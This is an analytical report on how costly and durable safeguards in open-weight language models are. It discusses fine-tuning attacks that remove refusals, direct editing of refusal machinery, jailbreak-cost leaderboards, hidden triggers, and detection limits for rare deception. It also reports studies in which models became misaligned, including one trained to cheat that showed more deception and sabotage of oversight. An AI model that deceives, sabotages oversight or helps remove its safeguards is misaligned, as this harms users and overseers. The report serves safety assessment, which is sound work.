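In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report greater persistence. They used reinforcement learning to reward fifteen traits, including truthfulness and corrigibility (staying open to correction by people). They then fine-tuned both the resulting model and a version from before the reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

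| Test | Before reinforcement learning | With rewarded traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the one with the rewarded traits. This could help against emergent misalignment. But Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the comparison model had gone through no reinforcement learning of this kind, so a large amount of any such training might have the same effect. The results don't yet give a modification cost, because they show only how far the scores fell after a harmful run, not how much training it takes to make them fall.

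### When 164 examples outweigh 190 million tokens

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of data sizes, using an invented task in which models assign crews to trading ships. A model could follow a charter of fair rules, which ignores price, or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. After general chat training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 sample assignments in which the cheapest crew was always the right choice under the charter. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

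They then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, changed to favor the cheapest crew, contrary to the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The paper gives the size of the conflicting data as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another, so the documents contained about 2,400 to 4,200 times as many tokens. In the reverse experiment, a model trained on documents about maximizing profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and 164 examples favoring the charter reduced this to 46%.

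The 164 examples were part of the training that first taught the model to do the task, so these numbers do not measure an attack on a finished model. The other 8,028 examples gave it no reason to prefer the charter. Demonstrating the charter in thousands of conflicting cases might have produced a sturdier preference. Baines and colleagues also ran most settings only once. Still, the result is a reason not to judge how firmly a model holds a disposition by how much text was used to train it.

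### Why a changed disposition is hard to see

After the 164 examples, the model still gave the charter's clauses correctly, and still stated a preference for following rules over profit, about as often as before. A tester who only talked to the model would have concluded that nothing had changed. But the model became much less likely to follow the charter as doing so got more expensive, whereas without the conflicting examples it kept following the charter even at higher prices. A test with only small price differences would therefore have missed much of the damage.

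Refusal is easier to measure. Lermen and colleagues' original Llama model refused nearly all harmful requests and the altered one hardly any, so five requests would usually be enough to tell them apart. Suppose instead that a model deceives its users once in 10,000 conversations. If *p* is the rate of a behavior, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent trials is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

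To have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs with probability *p* per conversation, a tester needs about 3/*p* conversations, or 30,000 if the rate is 1 in 10,000. To detect a doubling of that rate, the tester needs about 235,000 conversations from each model, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

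The calculation also assumes that the conversations include the situations in which the model misbehaves. In Khursheed and colleagues' first experiment, the original model still refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests but answered 82% of those rewritten as mathematics, so a standard refusal test would have found almost no misbehavior at any sample size. The same problem affects the repaired models in *Conditional misalignment*.

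Developers learn little about a model's other dispositions by testing one. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores on many alignment tests across OpenAI's models and found an average correlation of only about 0.1. Bad training can change many traits at once, as in emergent misalignment, but a developer can't infer from a good honesty score that a model also accepts oversight.

Looking inside the model may reveal dispositions that behavioral tests miss. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on data that was only 5% bad, none of its answers counted as misaligned, but the feature linked to bad characters was already more active. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, although it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests. But the conditions were favorable, because the researchers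 knew what kind of misbehavior to look for and could compare each model with a copy from just before a short fine-tuning run. Finding a disposition nobody has thought of would be harder.

### Whether this raises the cost or only the uncertainty

A modifier who can't tell whether an attack has worked might have to spend more on testing. For a model with 8 billion weights, generating 30,000 answers of 500 tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, at two per weight per token. Even at a tenth of the GPU speed assumed for training, that is just over two hours on one GPU. If the disposition shows only in long tasks of 100,000 tokens each, the same number of trials takes about 440 GPU-hours, or nearly $800. Testing would then cost far more than many of the fine-tuning runs described so far.

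Most attackers don't need to measure a model's honesty in general. Someone who wants a model to deceive customers wants it to do so often, on a task they have chosen, and can check that with a handful of conversations without testing whether it has also become dishonest about chemistry. The developer has claimed that the model is honest wherever it runs, and needs evidence about rare failures in situations nobody has listed. The difficulty of measurement therefore falls mainly on the developer and on anyone who assesses the claim. It makes the modification cost more uncertain but not much higher, and an assessor shouldn't treat the absence of published attacks on a model's honesty as a sign of resistance.

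A developer can narrow the uncertainty by replacing "honest" with a score on a named test, but then the bound covers only that test. An attacker could change behavior that the test doesn't measure without changing the score, as the 164 examples did with the conversational tests of the charter.

Measurement adds to the cost of modification when the change has to be complete. Suppose a company downloads a model that it suspects of hidden misbehavior and wants to remove that behavior. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples costs almost nothing, but the company then has to find out whether the behavior is gone or whether a particular prompt can still trigger it. An attacker who wants to install a rare behavior that others will not notice can check the result more easily, because the attacker already knows the trigger.

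## How many years a cost bound lasts

A claim about modification cost needs a date because attacks get cheaper. If the cost falls at a steady rate, a short formula converts today's cost into the number of years the claim will hold. But the rate is hard to choose, and the cost of defeating a safeguard can also drop suddenly.

### From a price to a lifetime

A 2026 online essay on open-weight models and biological risk tries to estimate how many years such a bound lasts. O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models of *Deep Ignorance* with about 10,000 fine-tuning updates, which the essay estimates cost about $200. It then considers two rates at which this cost could fall. At the slower rate, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year. At the faster rate, better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, so the cost falls by a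 factor of 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 annually.

Let *C* be what it costs to defeat a safeguard today, *B* the attacker's budget, and *r* the factor by which the cost falls each year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*r*ᵗ. The bound holds until that amount drops to *B*, so its lifetime in years is

*T* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln *r*.

A bound of $1 million against an attacker with $10,000 lasts 13.7 years if *r* is 1.4, but only 3.2 years if *r* is 4.2. If *C* is the essay's $200, the formula gives a negative number because the attacker can already afford the attack.

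The essay mostly starts from a period of time and calculates the cost required. It assumes that society needs about three years to put other defenses in place, and that defeating a safeguard should cost more than $10,000 throughout that time. The safeguard must then cost *B* · *r*³ to defeat today, which is about $27,000 at the slower rate and $741,000 at the faster one. These are roughly 140 and 3,700 times the $200 starting point.

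Because the time a bound lasts grows only with the logarithm of the cost, even a large improvement in a safeguard adds little time. Making a safeguard ten times as expensive to defeat adds 6.8 years at the slower rate and 1.6 years at the faster one, however strong it was before. By contrast, doubling an RSA key from 1024 to 2048 bits makes it roughly a billion times as much work to break, which would add more than 14 years even if costs fell by a factor of 4.2 each year.

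The $200 is probably a little high. The attack took O'Brien and colleagues about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour for an H100 in mid-October 2026. The attack would cost $93 at the transaction price and $120 at the advertised price. Halving *C* shortens the lifetime by about two years at the slower rate and six months at the faster one. More seriously, the $200 is the price of the attack they ran, not of restoring the missing knowledge.

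How long the bound lasts depends as much on *B* as on *C*. As the essay points out, anyone who can pay to make a biological weapon in a laboratory may not be put off by another $10,000. The million-dollar bound lasts half as long against a budget of $100,000 as it does against one of $10,000.

### Newer figures for the two rates

The essay took both of its rates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI and now has newer figures. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Epoch AI's underlying analysis gives a 90% confidence interval of 1.36 to 1.66. At rates in that range, the million-dollar bound would last between 9 and 15 years if only hardware improves. But performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved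 to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

These figures use purchase prices, but someone who needs a GPU for a day or two will rent one, and rental prices have changed differently. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) compares median hourly prices in October 2024 and November 2026. For chips released from 2020 to 2023, including the H100, the price rose from $1.35 to $1.60. For older chips it fell from $1.77 to $1.06, a factor of about 1.3 a year. For the newest group it more than doubled, though more powerful chips may have joined that group between the two dates. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices and attributed it to a surge in demand for AI services. By late November 2026 rental prices were falling again, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

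The essay treats 1.4 as the minimum for *r*, but for someone who rented the same kind of chip throughout those two years, *r* was slightly below 1. A developer shouldn't count on *r* staying that low, since a shortage can end within the lifetime of the claim.

The rate for algorithms is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3 or 4 a year, but questions what those estimates measure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50, though Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates a weighted average of 60 across levels of ability and a median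 of 16.

| Assumption | Yearly decline | Lifetime of a $1 million bound against $10,000 | Cost needed today to stay above $10,000 for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The essay, hardware only | 1.4 | 13.7 years | $27,000 |
| Epoch AI's newer hardware figure | 1.49 | 11.5 years | $33,000 |
| Newer hardware figure, algorithms 2 times | 2.98 | 4.2 years | $265,000 |
| The essay, with algorithms | 4.2 | 3.2 years | $741,000 |
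| Newer hardware figure, algorithms 10 times | 14.9 | 1.7 years | $33 million |
| Newer hardware figure, algorithms 50 times | 74.5 | 1.1 years | $4.1 billion |

Under Ho's best guess, the million-dollar bound lasts less than two years. At the top of Ho's range, defeating a safeguard would have to cost more than developing a leading model.

### Whether cheaper pretraining makes fine-tuning cheaper

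The estimates for algorithms concern training a model from scratch. Whether they also apply to changing a finished model depends on where the savings come from. Ho thinks the most important sources are better training data and a few inventions that save more as training runs get larger.

Researchers measure such an invention by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing the old method needs to reach the same performance (Forethought, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*). Ho describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's gain was 6.3 for a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 for one of 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations, far beyond the experiment's range, gives a gain of over 20,000.

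Someone who downloads a model gets little of this benefit. Most of the gain came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. A developer settles both before pretraining, and an attacker can't change them afterwards without building a different model.

Better data, however, can help an attacker, who can fine-tune on cleaner or better-chosen examples and have a newer model write them. Ho describes an early case in which a small model learned from a larger one and retained 97% of the larger model's ability using 3% of the original training compute. In Russinovich's tests of Fool's Gold, fine-tuning on another model's answers removed most of the deliberate errors. Improved training algorithms could also help an attacker.

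So fine-tuning probably gets cheaper faster than hardware alone would imply, but there is no reason to expect its cost to fall at the same rate as pretraining's. The direct evidence is one record in *Badllama 3*, where the GPU time needed to remove safety training fell more than tenfold between 2023 and 2024. That is as fast as Ho's best guess, but the record covers only a single year and ordinary safety training, which nobody had designed to resist removal.

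### Model size

A large model costs more to fine-tune than a small one, and the essay asks whether this could rescue the bound. It assumes that the cost follows a power law,

*C* = *C*₀ · (*N*/*N*₀)ᵏ,

where *N* is the number of weights and *C*₀ is the known cost at size *N*₀. Starting from $200 at 7 billion weights, a model with 700 billion would stay above $10,000 for three years if *k* were at least 1.1 at the slower rate of decline, or 1.8 at the faster one. With 70 billion weights, *k* would have to be 2.1 or 3.6.

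Rathi and Radford measured how the tamper resistance of data filtering changes with model size, as did Glarou and Jaggi, contrary to the essay's claim that nobody had published such measurements for any safeguard. Glarou and Jaggi's figures, for models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights, imply a *k* of about 0.9 for document filtering and 1.8 for DETER, their method of suppressing a subject during pretraining.

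DETER's exponent looks high enough for the largest models, but the starting cost is tiny. Undoing DETER on a model with 1.03 billion weights took about 43 seconds of GPU time, or three cents. Extending the trend to 700 billion weights gives a cost of about $3,000, though that is far too long an extrapolation to trust.

### The ceiling set by alternatives

Henderson and colleagues' 2022 proposal already implied a ceiling on modification cost, which is the price of training or obtaining an equivalent model. This ceiling affects how long a bound lasts because it also falls over time, probably faster than the cost of fine-tuning.

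Let *A* be the cost of the cheapest equivalent today, and let it fall by a factor *s* each year. The bound then fails as soon as either route becomes affordable:

*T* = min[ln(*C*/*B*) / ln *r*, ln(*A*/*B*) / ln *s*].

The essay's example is Evo 2, a model with 40 billion weights that was trained on DNA sequences instead of text for about $10 million. Suppose it had a safeguard that cost $1 million to defeat, and cheaper hardware alone cut that cost by a factor of 1.4 a year. Defeating the safeguard would then cost more than $10,000 for 13.7 years. But if the cost of training falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, training an equivalent model becomes cheaper than defeating the safeguard after 2.1 years, and costs less than $10,000 after 4.8 years (the essay's estimate is about six). Cheaper pretraining would therefore shorten the safeguard's lifetime against a $10,000 budget by nearly two-thirds,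 even if it didn't make fine-tuning cheaper.

The essay adds that the practical ceiling may be lower than the full cost of training, because an attacker needs only the part of the model's knowledge that serves their purpose. However, a newcomer who trains a model also needs data and skill, which the compute estimate leaves out.

For a leading language model, the ceiling depends more on what other developers release. If training costs fall 4.2-fold each year, a model that cost $300 million to train would take about seven years to fall within an attacker's budget of $10,000. Long before that, the attacker can probably download something as good. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, put open models a few months behind closed ones, and the *International AI Safety Report* put the gap at less than a year. If one of those open models has no comparable safeguard, *A* falls to the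 cost of a download. This was true of Kimi K3.1 Pro from the start, because a rival open-weight model already scored higher on the hacking test.

A bound can therefore outlast the next few releases only if other developers adopt safeguards about as strong. The essay calls this a single-defector problem, because one developer who declines is enough to lower the bound.

### Skill that software can supply

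An attack requires some skilled work, so a developer might state a bound in terms of skill, for example that the attack takes a specialist a month. Trends in chips and algorithms don't predict how long such a bound will last. The bound can fail when somebody turns the specialist's method into a program, or when an AI agent can do the specialist's job.

The first has already happened with refusals. Free software now automates the removal of a model's safeguards. In an NPR interview carried in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says that this used to be a job for a senior data scientist and that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it.

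No such program exists for a new defense, so the attacker needs a person or an AI agent that can study it. The RSA records of September 2026 suggest that AI agents are already good at adapting existing code. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports signs of AI help among the people who work on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of working days on which they completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. Because these people are professionals, the increase is weak evidence of what a novice could do.

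The kind of research that finds new attacks still seems harder for agents. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work (listed in *Our latest work*). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on first attempts. With help from models like these, an attacker can apply a published method but may still need an expert to invent a new one. That need ends once someone else publishes the method.

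Suppose, for example, that an attack needs $200 of computing and a month of a specialist's time at $15,000. If an agent can do the specialist's part for $500, the total cost falls from $15,200 to $700. At a rate of 4.2 times a year, a fall of that size would have taken over two years. Unlike specialists' wages, the agent's part then keeps getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance, including in software engineering, falls 5 to 10 times a year.

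The Common Criteria points system shows the same weakness. An attack that takes one expert six months scores 23 on time and expertise, which counts as "high". If an AI agent enables a layman to do it in two weeks, the score drops to 2. A developer who states a bound in terms of the attacker's skill should therefore say which AI tools the attacker may use, and test the claim again when better ones come out.

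### Why smooth decline is the optimistic case

*C* is the cost of the cheapest known attack, so *T* is the longest the safeguard can last for a given budget and rate of decline. A new method that cuts the cost by a factor *f* immediately shortens *T* by ln *f* / ln *r* years. Whatever the rate of decline, a tenfold cut halves the lifetime of the million-dollar bound, and a hundredfold cut ends it on the day the method is published.

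The direct edit that removes refusals came from a discovery of this kind. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Removing that part made models much more willing to answer. Nobody could have predicted the discovery from the price of chips or the number of fine-tuning updates a safeguard had survived.

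A rough way to account for such discoveries is to assign them a yearly probability *q*. The chance that a bound survives *T* years without one is then (1 − *q*)ᵀ. If *q* were 20%, the 13.7-year bound would have a 5% chance of lasting, and the 3.2-year bound a 49% chance. The 20% is a guess, and perhaps an optimistic one, since one of TAR's claims lasted four months and most later defenses did badly in the first broad tests by outsiders. Surviving several years of serious attempts would justify a lower *q* for a safeguard.

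### One copy is enough

If the first person to modify a model publishes the altered weights, others can use them without bearing the full cost of modification. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, there were over 6,000 models altered by direct editing in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, and these outnumbered models altered by other methods. Casper put the total number of models without safeguards at about 7,000 in November 2025. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* examined 8,608 repositories to study how people alter and redistribute open models. These counts are based on different search terms, so they can't be combined to show a trend. They also overstate the number of separate attacks, because people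 often upload the same altered model in several formats.

Russinovich noted that altered copies usually appear within days of a release. In November 2026 Stokel-Walker found an uploader advertising an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after Moonshot had released the weights. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that a Palo Alto startup also launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its safeguards, the month after the Chinese lab Z.ai released the original. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of edited versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss models have appeared since their release, which OpenAI had delayed for extra safety testing.

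If *n* people use an altered model and a download costs *D*, the average cost per person is

*C*/*n* + *D*.

A million-dollar modification shared by 1,000 users costs $1,000 per user. A company can recover the money by selling access, and a volunteer may never ask for it back. The relevant budget *B* is therefore the most that anyone willing to share the result would spend, which may be far more than a typical criminal has. A developer who sets *B* to a lone attacker's budget will overestimate how long the bound lasts.

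Hugging Face can make copies harder to find. Its rules forbid models designed for cyberattacks, and in early October 2026 it took down an edited version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had marketed for that purpose. Others remained, including another edited GLM-5.3 from the same creator. The cybersecurity researcher Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this differs from distributing such models to everyone. Removing copies from a large site might therefore keep some casual users from getting them, but it can't raise the cost for anyone who already has one.

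Ciphers don't have this problem to the same degree. After someone factors one RSA key, the next attacker can reuse the software but has to repeat the computation for any other key, so attacking *n* keys takes about *n* times as much computation as attacking one. All copies of an open-weight model are the same, so once someone has modified one copy, nobody else has to repeat the work. Giving each customer slightly different weights, as each RSA user has a different key, would not help, because people can share the modified model, and it works for anyone who downloads it.

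Sharing helps attackers most with changes that many people want, such as removing refusals, which is the subject of nearly all the published counts. Far fewer people would want a model with restored knowledge of dangerous biology, and those who made one might prefer to keep it private or fear prosecution. An attacker who wants a model to deceive one company's customers, or to misbehave on a secret trigger, is also unlikely to find a suitable copy online. In these cases, each attacker may still have to pay the full cost, so the lifetime formula with that attacker's own budget is a better guide.

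## Using a cost figure in a safety argument

Even with a reliable figure for modification cost, someone has to connect that cost to the harm attackers could do before judging whether a model is safe enough to release. Developers can do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Two arguments published in 2025 treat the attacker's effort in opposite ways. The first uses measurements of how long it takes to get around a hosted model's safeguards to estimate how many attackers would be deterred. The second assumes that attackers have already removed an open-weight model's safeguards and is based on what they could then do with the model.

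### Measuring the time needed to evade safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that an imaginary developer could make about an online AI assistant. The assistant would be dangerous without safeguards, and the developer wants to show that with them it adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm. The attackers have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and each spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

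The developer proceeds in four steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests like those an attacker would need to make.
2. A red team (testers who play the part of attackers) tries to get useful answers. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.
3. The developer adds time for safeguards that are easier to test separately. Testers keep their accounts when they would normally lose them, for example, but the developer adds the time that another team needed to get around a ban.
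4. The developer combines the curves, extends them to longer attacks, and uses the result in an "uplift model", which estimates the added harm.

Let *p*_pre(*t*) be an attacker's chance of success after *t* days with an assistant that has no safeguards. Suppose the attacker makes *Q* requests a day, and let *E*(*r*) be the extra days needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards. With safeguards, the chance of success *p*_post satisfies

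*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*).

Suppose an attacker who makes three requests a day would have a 10% chance of success after 60 days and 180 requests. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 40 days, the attacker reaches the same 10% chance only on day 100. Fewer people persist that long, so the expected harm falls. The yearly risk is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

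where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The added harm is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all.

Clymer and colleagues assume in their model that attempts are independent, that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, and that attackers ask the same questions in the same order as they would without safeguards. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but think a developer can make all of them conservative. They also describe the parameters as highly uncertain.

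### Why the argument needs a developer who can respond

The measured curve can become outdated after launch, when many more people start looking for weaknesses and sharing what they find. The developer in the example therefore keeps the red team working and promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month, or to restrict access if no fix works. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method of getting the assistant to answer almost any request. The simulated risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers needed time to carry out their plans. A month would be too slow for harms that attackers can carry out in days.

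The other safeguards also depend on control of the service. They include identity checks, filters on requests and answers, and daily updates against newly found jailbreaks. The developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice. The safety case also relies on a judgment that nobody outside the company seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. That judgment is false for a model that anyone can download.

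If the weights are public, an attacker spends a fixed time *m* removing the refusals and then needs no further evasion for any request, so in the same formula *E*(*r*) = *m* for every *r*. If *m* is one day, the attacker reaches a 10% chance of success on day 61 instead of day 60. If someone has already published an altered copy, *m* is the time it takes to find and download it. In this model, a modification cost reduces risk only if it is large compared with the weeks or months the attacker expects to spend anyway. The developer also can't restrict access to public weights during the three months before the risk crosses the threshold.

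### A price for finding a jailbreak

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, measure effort in dollars. Their group, the research organization FAR.AI, tested four closed models in July 2026 by assembling known jailbreak techniques into many combinations. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a subject. Their metric is the expected cost of finding one:

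cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before success.

The imagined attacker tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker then tests the remaining combinations on 103 requests. The metric also adjusts for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick give an attacker fewer independent chances than ten different tricks.

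| Model | Chemical | Biological | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Random search found no universal jailbreak in the cells marked "over $14,200". If *n* random attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*, which sets a lower bound on the expected cost of finding a success. A list of failed attacks usually can't provide such a bound. This one applies only to an attacker who picks combinations at random from the same pool, and it depends on the size of the test. Doubling the number of failed attempts would roughly double the bound without any change to the model.

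Attackers with some judgment do much better than random search. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal in at least one subject against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 combinations chosen by experts, 385 met that standard against Grok and 231 against Gemini, which are success rates about 12 and 26 times as high. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and they assumed an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They regard the figures as a way to compare models, not as absolute prices for attackers without that software.

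A developer could calculate a similar bound for fine-tuning attacks. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials of each attack on each model. If all 40 had failed for some model, the success rate for settings chosen in the same way would probably be below 7.5%, so an attacker would need at least 13 trials on average to succeed. At a few dollars per fine-tuning job, the bound would be well under $100.

### Assuming that modification succeeds

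Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI used a safety argument that doesn't require the model's refusals to last. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI's researchers attacked the model themselves. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, which had little effect on its other abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

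The hypothetical attacker has technical expertise, can collect specialist data, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on GPU time, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. Even $1 million, the low end of that budget, is 400,000 times the $2.50 it cost to remove Llama 3 70B's safety training in 2024.

OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities has a threshold called "High", which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The researchers used o3, a closed OpenAI model, for comparison because OpenAI had already judged it to be below High in both subjects.

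In biology, they trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to find. The resulting model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the rival open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

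In cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones.

This argument also gives a lower bound on cost. It is based on the capability an attacker can reach with a fixed budget, whereas most work on tamper resistance looks for the smallest budget that achieves a given result. If an attacker with several million dollars can't bring the model up to High, then reaching High costs more than that. The bound is far larger than any for removing refusals because the attacker has to teach the model something new, not just get it to use what it already knows.

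This bound has the same logical weakness as others based on failed attacks. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short: their datasets were fairly small, their software for running the model as an agent was simple, and they did not add back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. The evaluation organization METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days. The model card lists which recommendations OpenAI adopted and which it did not.

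Another weakness is the comparison with o3. Less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI published a report on ChatGPT Agent, a newer system that it treated as High in biology. The distance between o3 and the threshold may therefore have been small, and better tools for running gpt-oss could bring it closer to the threshold without any change to the weights.

The argument also provides little evidence about a model's dispositions. Someone can fine-tune a model to deceive customers even if it is too weak to help build a weapon.

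### Comparing a release with what is already available

Wallace and colleagues also argued that gpt-oss added little risk because other open-weight models already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. They had not fine-tuned those other models for harm, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do. But they warned that if developers consider only the risk each release adds, a series of small increases could reach a dangerous level. Developers therefore also have to consider the absolute risk.

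Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, in July 2026. Its safety argument relied mainly on how much risk Inkling would add beyond that of existing open-weight models. According to the *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the company estimated the model's dangerous abilities partly by testing versions with suppressed refusals. It also ran a worst-case fine-tuning study, and four outside organizations tested Inkling before release. The company concluded that Inkling probably added no material risk.

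Thinking Machines did not rely on Inkling's refusals as a lasting safeguard. The model sometimes complied with harmful requests that users disguised as role-play or phrased indirectly, and the model card advises businesses to put separate filters around it. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines, 2026) adds that staying behind the most dangerous models is not enough by itself, because a model that is easier to customize or obtain could still make harmful abilities easier to use.

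Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general procedure. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an organization that works on AI safety, and the GLM developer Z.ai. It asks developers to judge a model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of its weights, and to sort releases into three zones:

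- Green: the risk is acceptable even from altered copies, so the developer can publish the weights.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, such as access for vetted users or a staged release.
- Red: the developer suspends the release.

A safety argument for a model in the green zone doesn't need a modification cost figure, since the developer has already accepted what altered copies can do. In the yellow zone, a reliable bound on modification cost could in principle justify wider access. But Tse and colleagues doubt current safeguards and the tests of their durability, so they want developers to report wider uncertainty for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

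The framework also distinguishes four kinds of modifier: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of the original developer. It sets no budgets for them. A bound that covers only ordinary users is of little use once the weights are public, because altered copies spread.

### A complete cost claim

The basic claim in this field includes a date, a modifier, a disposition and a budget. A safety argument also needs the evidence for the claim, the confidence that evidence justifies, and the events that would make the developer reconsider. The table gives two complete claims about an imaginary chat model with 8 billion weights, and all its numbers are illustrative.

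| Part of the claim | Accidental change | Deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition and test | Refuses at least 95% of 1,000 harmful requests, half of them unpublished | The same |
| Modifier and access | A customer with the weights and standard fine-tuning software at its usual settings | A professional team with the weights, a description of the defense, every published attack and current AI agents |
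| Budget | Up to 100,000 harmless examples | $10,000 for computing, data and labor, including failed attempts |
| What counts as success | Refusals fall below 90% and the model still does the customer's task | The model gives useful answers to over half the requests, and its general scores and answer quality fall by at most 10% |
| Evidence | 300 jobs sampled from typical uses, with no such change in any of them | Three outside teams, each with $42,000 and a large prize for success, all fail |
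| Confidence | 95% that fewer than 1 in 100 such jobs cause the change | A judgment, perhaps 70%, that no method within the budget exists |
| Expiry | Two years | One year |
| Events that reopen it | New default software, a new kind of customer data, or a report of lost refusals | A successful attack on a similar defense, an altered copy online, a much better AI agent, or a sharp fall in prices |

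The accidental claim can rest on statistics, as the leaderboard does. If none of 300 randomly chosen jobs removes the refusals, the true rate is probably below 3/300, or 1%. Random sampling is appropriate because these customers are not looking for the most damaging settings, but the sample has to resemble the jobs they actually run. With 500 tokens per example, each job takes about 2.2 hours on one GPU, so all 300 would cost less than $2,000 at the H100 rental price of $2.74 an hour.

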